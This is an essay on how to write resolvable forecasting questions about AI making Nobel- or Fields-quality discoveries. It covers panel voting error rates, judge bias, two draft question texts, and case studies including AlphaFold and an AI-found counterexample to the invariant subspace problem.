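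Some subjects would also have few past winners to compare with. Lab Manager's *Nobel Prize-Winning Work Is Concentrated in Minority of Scientific Fields* describes a study in which more than half of the Nobels went to five of 114 fields, including particle physics and neuroscience. Heron's dementia finding could be compared with many past winners, but a discovery about coral reefs with almost none. Counting citations would not solve this, because almost all the prizewinning papers in the study had fewer citations than many others from the same time.

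### A threshold of one past winner in four

"Nobel quality" doesn't specify how significant a discovery must be, but pairwise comparison can set a threshold. For example, a new discovery could qualify only if judges prefer it to at least a quarter of past prize-winning discoveries in its field.

If a discovery must beat a quarter of past winners, roughly three-quarters of those winners would themselves pass. Requiring it to beat half would be too strict, because about half of the real winners would fail. Requiring it to beat only one would be too lenient, since it could qualify by beating the committee's worst choice. The exact fraction is a matter of judgment, but forecasters can see it and argue about it beforehand.

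The wording can still be ambiguous. Suppose that 30% of judges prefer Heron's finding to each past discovery. Heron's finding has then won 30% of all comparisons, which is more than a quarter, but it has not won a majority of judges against any past discovery. To avoid this, the question writer could draw 20 past discoveries at random and require a majority of judges to prefer Heron's finding to at least five of them.

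Using the overall share of comparisons is less work for each judge, who needs to see only a few pairs, but it requires a large sample. If Heron's true share is 30%, a survey of 100 independent comparisons has about an 11% chance of putting it below 25%. With 1,370 comparisons, the number in the physics survey, the chance is negligible.

Physicists rated the interwar discoveries highest, so a list of past winners from the 1920s would set a harder test than one from the 1980s. The writer should choose the list before the question opens, when nobody knows which discovery it will help or hurt.

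### What an eligibility waiver should cover

A resolution panel is a group of named experts who judge whether a discovery meets the criterion. Under an eligibility waiver, they ignore the rules about who may win, so the question writer has to specify which rules are waived.

For a Nobel question, the waiver should cover the requirement that a winner be a person, the limit of three winners, the exclusion of the dead and the need for a nomination. For a Fields Medal question, it should also cover the age limit. The waiver should keep the requirements that the work be important and that experts have good reason to believe it.

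The panel should judge the result, and a separate test should establish what the AI contributed. Asking instead whether the work would have won if a human had done it makes the answer depend on the committee's timing again, because an excellent discovery can lose to a better one every year. It also invites the judges to reward effort. Testing 10 million compounds by hand would take a chemist heroic effort, while a machine could do the tests routinely, but patients would benefit equally from the drug.

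Judges also need time. Schindler found that the physics prize came a median of seven years after the observation for discoveries that theory had predicted, and a median of 15.5 years after the explanation for discoveries that were a surprise. Part of that delay is time spent waiting behind other candidates for the prize, which a panel can avoid. The difference still suggests that surprising results are harder to assess, so the judges should be able to postpone a vote.

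### Nine judges and six votes

Suppose a panel has nine judges, a discovery needs six yes votes to pass, and each judge is wrong 20% of the time. If the judges err independently, the chance that exactly *k* of them are wrong is C(9, *k*) × 0.2<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.8<sup>9−*k*</sup>, where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from nine.

An undeserving result passes if at least six judges are wrong. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine gives about 0.3%. A deserving result fails if at least four are wrong, which happens about 9% of the time. Changing the number of votes needed trades one error for the other:

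| Yes votes needed | An undeserving result passes | A deserving result fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 26% |

Requiring six votes makes sense when a false yes is worse than a false no. A false yes usually settles the question permanently, while a discovery that fails narrowly might get another vote when there is more evidence.

But small error rates add up, because the first discovery to pass settles the question. If the panel votes on 100 undeserving results, the chance that at least one passes is about 26%. Calegari counted more than 700 papers in a single OpenAI release in October 2026. With 700 undeserving papers, the chance would be 88%. The panel should therefore consider only a short list, perhaps of results that other laboratories have confirmed and outside experts have nominated.

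### When the judges share a bias

The calculation fails if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that in one case out of ten something misleads the whole panel, such as excitement about an undeserving result, or prejudice against machines when the result is good. Each judge is wrong 80% of the time in those cases and 13.3% of the time in the rest, so the average error rate is still 20%.

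| | An undeserving result passes | A deserving result fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 0.3% | 9% |
| Shared bias in one case out of ten | 9% | 12% |
| All nine always vote alike | 20% | 20% |

A false yes is now 30 times as likely, even though the individual judges are no less accurate than before. If the judges always agreed, a panel of nine would be no more accurate than one judge. Recruiting more judges with the same bias wouldn't help. With hundreds of them and the same two-thirds rule, an undeserving result would pass about 10% of the time, because the panel would approve it whenever something misled them all.

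King makes a similar point about evidence, that ten papers analysing the same dataset are not ten independent confirmations. Likewise, nine neuroscientists who trained in the same few laboratories are not nine independent judges, and neither are nine people who consult the same AI model. King cites an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone.

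Nobel laureates are an obvious choice for the panel, but many already have opinions about AI. Michael Levitt told Grove that Anthropic's Claude Code was now "equivalent to a colleague" and expected machines to carry out all experiments in less than ten years. Walter Gilbert, who won the chemistry prize in 1980, was sceptical that an AI could win without major human help, because models learn from papers that contain errors and because big discoveries come from unexpected results. (His second point holds for 19 of Schindler's 33 discoveries; the other 14 confirmed predictions.) Yaghi did not expect AI to matter more than people in prizewinning research within his lifetime. In AFP's *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026), two of the 2026 medicine laureates welcomed AI provided that researchers use it as a tool and do not rely on it entirely.

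A panel of nine people who all think like Gilbert, or all like Levitt, would be a bad idea. The question writer can reduce the risk of bias by choosing judges with different views, specialities and employers, excluding anyone with a financial interest in the AI, and collecting written votes before the judges talk to each other. Where possible, the judges should read an account of the finding that does not reveal who or what made it. This would be impractical for a famous result, which the judges would already have seen in the news.

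### What a judgment of quality leaves untested

Even a perfect panel would settle only whether the discovery was good enough. King's conditions for meeting the Nobel Turing Challenge go further:

| Condition | What King requires | Does a judgment of prize quality test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | A genuinely new and important discovery | Importance, yes. Novelty, only if someone searches earlier work |
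| Causal machine contribution | The system contributes the decisive idea and does not merely retrieve it | No |
| Documented autonomy | A clear record shows a high level of autonomy | No |
| Evidence | Compelling experimental or formal support | Yes |
| Verification | The result survives independent replication or checking | Yes, if the panel waits for it |
| Communication | The system reports the result with its limitations | No |
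| Repeatability | The system succeeds on more than one problem | No |

Novelty is hard to judge because an idea can be new to all nine judges and still appear in an old patent. King wants the search for earlier work to cover papers, preprints, patents, databases and any other sources the model could use. A new combination of known facts can count as novel if the system's contribution was not trivial.

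The untested conditions on contribution and autonomy matter most, because without them the panel might approve an excellent human discovery credited to an AI. King wants the record to show who chose the problem, supplied the key hypothesis, designed the experiment, fixed failures and interpreted the result. He also wants each human intervention weighed by its scientific importance. Replacing a bottle of reagent hardly matters, but an expert who quietly repairs the AI's reasoning may have made the discovery. A panel of neuroscientists could judge the AI's contribution and autonomy if it had the full logs, but it would need to vote on them separately from the finding's importance.

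Part of Hell's objection applies again when Heron reports the finding. If Heron overstates the finding or doesn't mention that it applies to only one form of dementia, the biologists will have to work out the finding's limits themselves. The finding could still be of prize quality, but Heron would have done less of the scientific work than King requires.

A human can win a Nobel Prize for one great discovery, so a question about the first AI-made discovery of prize quality need not require the AI to make such discoveries repeatedly. A question about whether anyone has met the Nobel Turing Challenge does need that requirement, because it is part of the challenge.

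## A wording that can be resolved, applied to real cases

Most of the earlier questions went wrong because the writer left a choice for forecasters or judges to make later. The criterion drafted here settles each choice in advance, for a question that opens on 1 January 2027 and runs to the end of 2040. Its strict version relies only on documents that the prize-awarding bodies publish, and its fuller version uses a panel.

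### Choosing the clauses

The writer should first state which of the four readings is meant. Two are not useful, because an award to an AI mainly tests the prize rules and people have already won prizes for building AI. The strict text uses an award for a discovery made by AI, which official documents can confirm. The fuller text uses a prize-quality discovery made by AI, which judges have to assess. Stating the reading helps prevent a repeat of October 2024, when people on X thought that AI itself had won a Nobel Prize.

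The next clause sets the AI's share of the work. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, describes a typical hard case in which a person chooses the problem, writes hundreds or thousands of prompts and selects the final argument, while the AI writes the mathematics. King's scale of autonomy does not measure the AI's share in such cases. At level 3, a system selects and executes its own experiments. Heron would fall short because the two biologists do its laboratory work, while a robot with a mediocre idea could qualify.

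A better question is who supplied the ideas. Guo's list of human contributions that deserve credit is a useful guide, but a question about AI's ability should leave out the choice of problem, since human scientists also win prizes for solving problems that others posed. It should also leave out encouragement. Anthropic says Claude reached its August 2026 result on the Riemann zeta function only after "some encouraging prompts", but a prompt to keep going contains no mathematics. The judges should not count the ideas, because anyone can split one idea into two.

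Press reports are too imprecise to prove an AI's share of a discovery, and labels on papers are also insufficient. The Associated Press headline credited Levent Alpöge with the Riemann proof "with the help of AI", while Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, writes that Alpöge gave more of the credit to the AI. The mathematics repository Hexagon labels each deposit by who mainly wrote the text and how much of it a human understands, but a person can write up a proof that an AI found. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements of AI use, but a question writer can't assume that they will.

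*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), written after a survey of mathematicians that received more than 600 replies, contains a better list of what AI companies should publish: the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken, the estimated cost, and how the AI came to work on the problem. A company that releases many results at once should also report how many comparable problems its models failed to solve. This helps a panel judge how much sorting people did before they found the good result. The fuller text requires complete transcripts, because a summary written by the company would not be enough for the panel. This demand is realistic, since Anthropic published detailed transcripts for the August result.

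Both texts judge importance by the standard of the three Nobel science prizes and, for mathematics, the Fields Medal. They leave out the Breakthrough Prizes, which a private foundation could give to an AI as a gesture, and the Turing Award, which often honours people for building AI. The strict text requires a real award, so it cannot waive the eligibility rules. The fuller text waives them all, which prevents the question from wrongly resolving to no because the AI's human partner is dead, too old or one of 400 collaborators.

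The fuller text relies on nine judges and requires six votes for a yes, because a false yes would settle the question permanently. The judges vote separately on the AI's share of the work and on the importance of the finding. Otherwise, a judge impressed by a great result might be lenient about who made it.

The fuller text dates a discovery by when adequate evidence became public, rather than when the discovery was made, announced or judged. For a theorem, that is the day the proof came out. For an experimental finding, it is the day of the first independent confirmation, since many exciting results fail to replicate. Outsiders cannot check when a private discovery was made, and the date of a judgment depends on how busy the judges are. Heron's date would be 2032, even if the panel did not vote until 2034.

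A prize can also change before the question closes. In Manifold's market on suspended animation, the rules for a successor prize could conflict with those for a dissolved prize. The strict text avoids this by specifying who can name a successor. It also excludes prizes for AI systems alone, because the best entry in a weak year might be poor. The fuller text hardly needs such a clause, because it compares new findings with a list of past winners fixed when the question opens.

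The last clause covers annulment, which cancels the question without an answer. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. Bosse and colleagues also had an expert check 100 computer-generated questions by hand. Three needed annulment because the data were unavailable, and for two of those the named source did not publish the kind of data the question required. A Nobel citation rarely specifies who did what, so the strict text could easily have the same fault. To avoid this, the text treats silence about the AI's role as a no. People should make the final decision on annulment, because the automated system that Bosse and colleagues tested caught only one of the three questions that needed it.

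### The strict text

**Will a Nobel science prize or a Fields Medal go to an AI-made discovery by the end of 2040?**

1. This question resolves yes if, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2040, a prize-awarding body announces a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry, or physiology or medicine, or a Fields Medal, for a discovery that it officially credits to an AI system.
2. The only admissible sources are the citation, the press release and any background document that the same body publishes within 30 days of the announcement.
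3. The body credits an AI system if it states in those documents that the system, not the people directing it, supplied the decisive idea or step. A statement that the winner built or used an AI system is not enough. If the documents do not specify who supplied the decisive idea or step, the prize does not count.
4. The winner can be a person, an organisation or an AI system.
5. Two readers, whom the host of the question names before it opens, decide separately. If they disagree, a third reader named at the same time decides.
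6. The date of the milestone is the date of the announcement.
7. A prize still counts if it changes its name or begins to admit AI systems. A replacement counts only if the original body officially names it as the successor. A prize that only AI systems can win does not count.
8. If one prize ends without a successor, the question continues with the others. If all four end before any award has met these terms, the host annuls the question. In every other case it resolves no.

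### The fuller text

**Will an AI make a discovery of Nobel or Fields quality by the end of 2040?**

1. This question resolves yes if a panel decides that an AI system made a discovery of prize quality whose date, under clause 7, falls between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2040.
2. A discovery is one finding that a person can state on its own, such as a theorem, a cause or a treatment. A collection of separate predictions is not one finding. The same finding must pass both votes below.
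3. First vote: at least six of nine judges agree that the AI system, not the people directing it, supplied the decisive ideas or steps. People may choose the topic, encourage the system, carry out experiments it designed, check the result and edit the text. A key hypothesis, reformulation or construction from them counts against the AI, as does picking the right answer from a long, unranked list.
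4. The developer must give the judges the name and version of the model, the complete dated transcripts, including every human message, and a list of its other attempts on comparable problems. The judges may read these in confidence but must publish their reasons. Without an adequate record, the finding does not count.
5. Second vote: at least six of nine judges rank the finding above five or more of 20 past discoveries. The host draws these at random before the question opens, from Nobel-winning work in the same field or, for mathematics and theoretical computer science, from Fields citations that name a particular result. A finding that has won a Nobel science prize passes without this vote.
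6. The judges ignore all rules about who can win, including those on personhood, age, death, nomination and the number of winners. They also ignore whether a rival finding deserved that year's prize more.
7. A theorem needs a proof that a computer or independent specialists have checked, and its date is the day the proof became public. Any other finding needs an independent confirmation, and its date is the day the first one became public.
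8. Before the question opens, the host names nine judges and three reserves for each of the four fields. None may have a financial interest in an AI developer. They consider only findings that two outside specialists have nominated, and they vote in writing before any discussion. They may postpone a vote, but not beyond 31 December 2043.
9. Changes to the prizes have no effect on the list of past discoveries.
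10. The host annuls the question if no finding has passed and a panel cannot fill its nine seats for a vote. Disagreement among the judges is not a reason to annul. If no finding passes, the question resolves no.

### Delay, money and disagreement

| | Strict text | Fuller text |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after the discovery | About 20 years, at the usual pace of the Nobel | Months for a theorem, perhaps two or three years for an experiment |
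| Money | Roughly 23 hours of reading in total | Roughly $40,000 a year |
| Disagreement | Little about whether there was an award, some about what the body credited | Likely on both votes, with a rule for settling it |

The reading-time estimate assumes 42 Nobel science prizes and at most 12 Fields Medals between 2027 and 2040. Bosse and colleagues found that resolving an ordinary question by hand took 13 minutes on average. At that speed, two readers who each read all 54 announcements would need about 23 hours combined, though long background documents would take longer.

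The panel figure assumes three nominated findings a year, ten hours of work per judge on each, and pay of $150 an hour. That comes to 270 hours and $40,500 a year, or $567,000 over 14 years if no finding passes. Recruiting 36 judges and 12 reserves would cost extra. The fuller text makes sense for a well-funded forecasting tournament but not for a casual bet.

The strict text takes little work to resolve, but the delay between discovery and prize is a serious defect. At the usual pace, a discovery made in 2027 would win its prize in 2047, seven years after the question closed. A forecaster could be certain that AI will make great discoveries in 2027 and still reasonably answer no.

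### Five cases

Three of the test cases are real: AlphaFold, the Riemann hypothesis proof, and Claude's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. The other two are invented.

In the first invented case, Tern, an AI laboratory's system, works out what causes a fatal lung disease and designs a drug to stop it. The laboratory's director, a doctor, chooses the disease and runs the first trial, with results reported in 2032. An independent trial confirms the result in 2034. The director wins the medicine prize in 2039, and the press release describes Tern as a valuable tool.

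In the other, a company's AI discovers a new class of catalysts and publishes the work in 2030 under the name of a chemist who does not exist. Another laboratory confirms it in 2031. The company admits the deception in 2036 and hands over its transcripts, but the work never wins a prize.

The table ignores the opening date of 2027 and treats each case as if it had happened while the question was open.

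| Case | Strict text | Fuller text |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not met, because there has been no award | Doubtful, leaning yes, dated 20 November 2026 |
| Invariant subspace problem | Not met, and unlikely ever to be | Probably yes, dated 2 December 2026 |
| Tern's drug | No | Yes, dated 2034 |
| The false chemist | No | Yes if the transcripts are genuine, dated 2031 |

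AlphaFold does not qualify under either text, even though it led to a Nobel Prize. The strict text excludes it because the prize was for a method that people designed. Under the fuller text, the method is important enough but was not made by AI, and no single predicted structure is known to be of prize quality. AlphaFold therefore fails the rule that the same finding must pass both votes. Without that rule, a trader could claim a yes by pointing to the importance of the method and the AI's authorship of the predictions.

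The Riemann proof would easily pass the vote on quality. The Clay Mathematics Institute's wait for human understanding would make no difference, because the fuller text requires only a checked proof. This requirement also protects the question from online noise. Singal describes how many people amplified a supposed debunking of the proof, although the Lean code was public.

It is harder to decide whether the Riemann proof is AI-made, because Alpöge steered Claude towards the framework. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that a sceptic can always describe a joint discovery as the work of humans using AI as a tool. The transcripts could counter this objection if they showed that any specialist would have made Alpöge's suggestions.

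### The counterexample signed by Claude

The invariant subspace problem is about linear operators, which are rules that transform vectors while preserving addition and scaling. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that the operator only scales. The line through that vector is an invariant subspace because the operator maps every point on the line to a point on the same line. Invariant subspaces let mathematicians break a complicated operator into simpler pieces.

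The problem is whether something similar always holds in infinitely many dimensions. Specifically, it is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional, separable complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Such a space has lengths and angles like ordinary space. The standard example, ℓ², consists of infinite lists of complex numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum. An operator is bounded if it never stretches a vector by more than some fixed factor.

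Mathematicians had worked on this problem since the 1930s, according to Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, covers the later results. In 1954 Aronszajn and Smith proved that the answer is yes for compact operators, which behave somewhat like finite-dimensional ones. In 1973 Victor Lomonosov extended this to nontrivial operators that commute with a compact one, meaning the order in which the two act makes no difference. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in Banach spaces, a more general setting, but the Hilbert space case stayed open.

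Several mathematicians thought they had solved it. In January 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew the proof. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville separately posted papers that also answered yes.

On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed "Claude, Anthropic", that answers the invariant subspace problem in the negative by constructing a bounded operator on ℓ² whose only closed invariant subspaces are zero and the whole space. A closing note dates the proof to 14 November and attributes it to an internal research version of Claude. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument, and worked with Claude on the wording.

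The construction begins with nilpotent operators on finite-dimensional spaces, which send every vector to zero when applied enough times. Claude extended these operators to larger and larger spaces, and the sequence converges to the operator in the theorem. In the proof, assuming that this operator has a nontrivial closed invariant subspace leads to a contradiction.

Part of the method came from a construction in an October result by OpenAI on hyperinvariant subspaces, which Claude read on 5 November while working on the problem. A subspace is hyperinvariant for an operator T if every operator that commutes with T maps the subspace into itself. This condition is stricter than invariance, so an operator can lack hyperinvariant subspaces and still have invariant ones.

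OpenAI also built its operator from blocks, but separated them with projections that commute with the operator. That method could not settle the harder problem. If a projection *P* commutes with an operator *T*, then *T*(*Px*) = *P*(*Tx*), so *T* maps the range of *P* into itself. The range of any such nontrivial projection is therefore an invariant subspace, which the counterexample must not have. Claude instead linked copies of the same block through small perturbations.

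Anthropic released a Lean version with the paper. Matemáticas y sus fronteras cautions that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, and notes small differences, such as a factor of two in one estimate. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), an outside audit by Go Check Yourself, dealt with the main worry. It reports that three proof checkers accepted the argument and that the formal statement is the Hilbert space problem, not a weaker version. The Lean proof has 3,753 lines, compared with 17 million for the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a walkthrough for human readers.

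This is a stronger case for an AI-made discovery than the Riemann proof. The people named in the public account checked and edited the argument, which the fuller text allows. The result builds on OpenAI's published work, but that does not weaken the case, because the test compares the AI with the people directing it, and human mathematicians also build on published work. In April 2026 Barkeshli and colleagues wrote that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in narrow searches, and this result is a good candidate for the first.

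The panel would still need the transcripts. Antipov notes that Anthropic has not disclosed exactly which model found the proof. How Claude came to read OpenAI's construction would also matter. The decisive idea was human if an employee supplied the construction and advised Claude to couple the blocks, but it was Claude's if the employee only suggested some recent reading. On quality, solving a famous problem that defeated specialists for decades should beat five of 20 past results, though some judges may prefer work that opened up a new theory.

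This result would probably never count under the strict text, because a Fields Medal goes to an individual mathematician and the paper has no human author. The strict text therefore becomes harder to satisfy as an AI does more of the work.

### Where the two texts disagree

The fuller and strict texts give the same answer only for AlphaFold. In the other four cases, the answer is yes or possibly yes under the fuller text, but no or not yet resolvable under the strict one. Tern's drug shows the difference best. It is an AI-made discovery that won a Nobel Prize, yet it doesn't count under the strict text because the Nobel Assembly called Tern a tool and the readers can't look at the laboratory's records.

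The strict text could also produce a wrong yes. This would happen if the Assembly had written that Tern found the cause of the disease, but the transcripts showed that the director had suggested it. The fuller text would prevent this error, which is the main reason to pay for a panel.

Two cases remain doubtful even under the fuller text. One is the Riemann proof, where experts with every transcript might still disagree about how much the choice of framework mattered. Under the six-vote rule, a five-to-four vote would resolve as no, but the vote count would be more informative than that result because it would show how close the decision was.

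The other case is the false chemist. As Pennock argues, scientists have a duty to disclose what their AI agents contributed, and this company hid its AI's contribution for six years. It could also have hidden the work of human chemists by editing them out of the transcripts. A dated copy of the transcripts, held by an outside party since 2030, would remove most of the doubt. Without one, the judges should probably vote no.

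These cases are also a reason to ask about each field separately. Mathematics probably reached the fuller standard in 2026, so a single question covering all fields that opens in 2027 may resolve yes within months because of another theorem. That result would not help forecasters estimate when an AI will find the cause of a disease.

### Rewriting "AI wins a Fields Medal by 2030"

This short sentence has several faults. It does not specify whether the winner must be an AI, and "by 2030" might exclude 2030 itself, the only year before 2034 when the Union is due to award medals. A better version keeps the medal but lets a human receive it:

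**Will a 2030 Fields Medal honour a theorem that an AI proved?** This resolves yes if the International Mathematical Union awards a Fields Medal at its 2030 congress, the official citation names a theorem, and the paper or statement that first announced the proof credits an AI system with the decisive step. Otherwise it resolves no. The winner may be human, and the citation need not mention AI. If the Union postpones the congress, the question stays open until the congress takes place. If the congress hasn't taken place by the end of 2032, the host annuls the question.

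This version needs no panel, but it relies on the honesty of whoever announced the proof. It is mainly a question about what the Fields committee will choose to honour. A writer who cares about AI's ability should drop the medal requirement and use the fuller text for mathematics alone, with a harder condition, such as requiring the AI to choose the problem as well as solve it.
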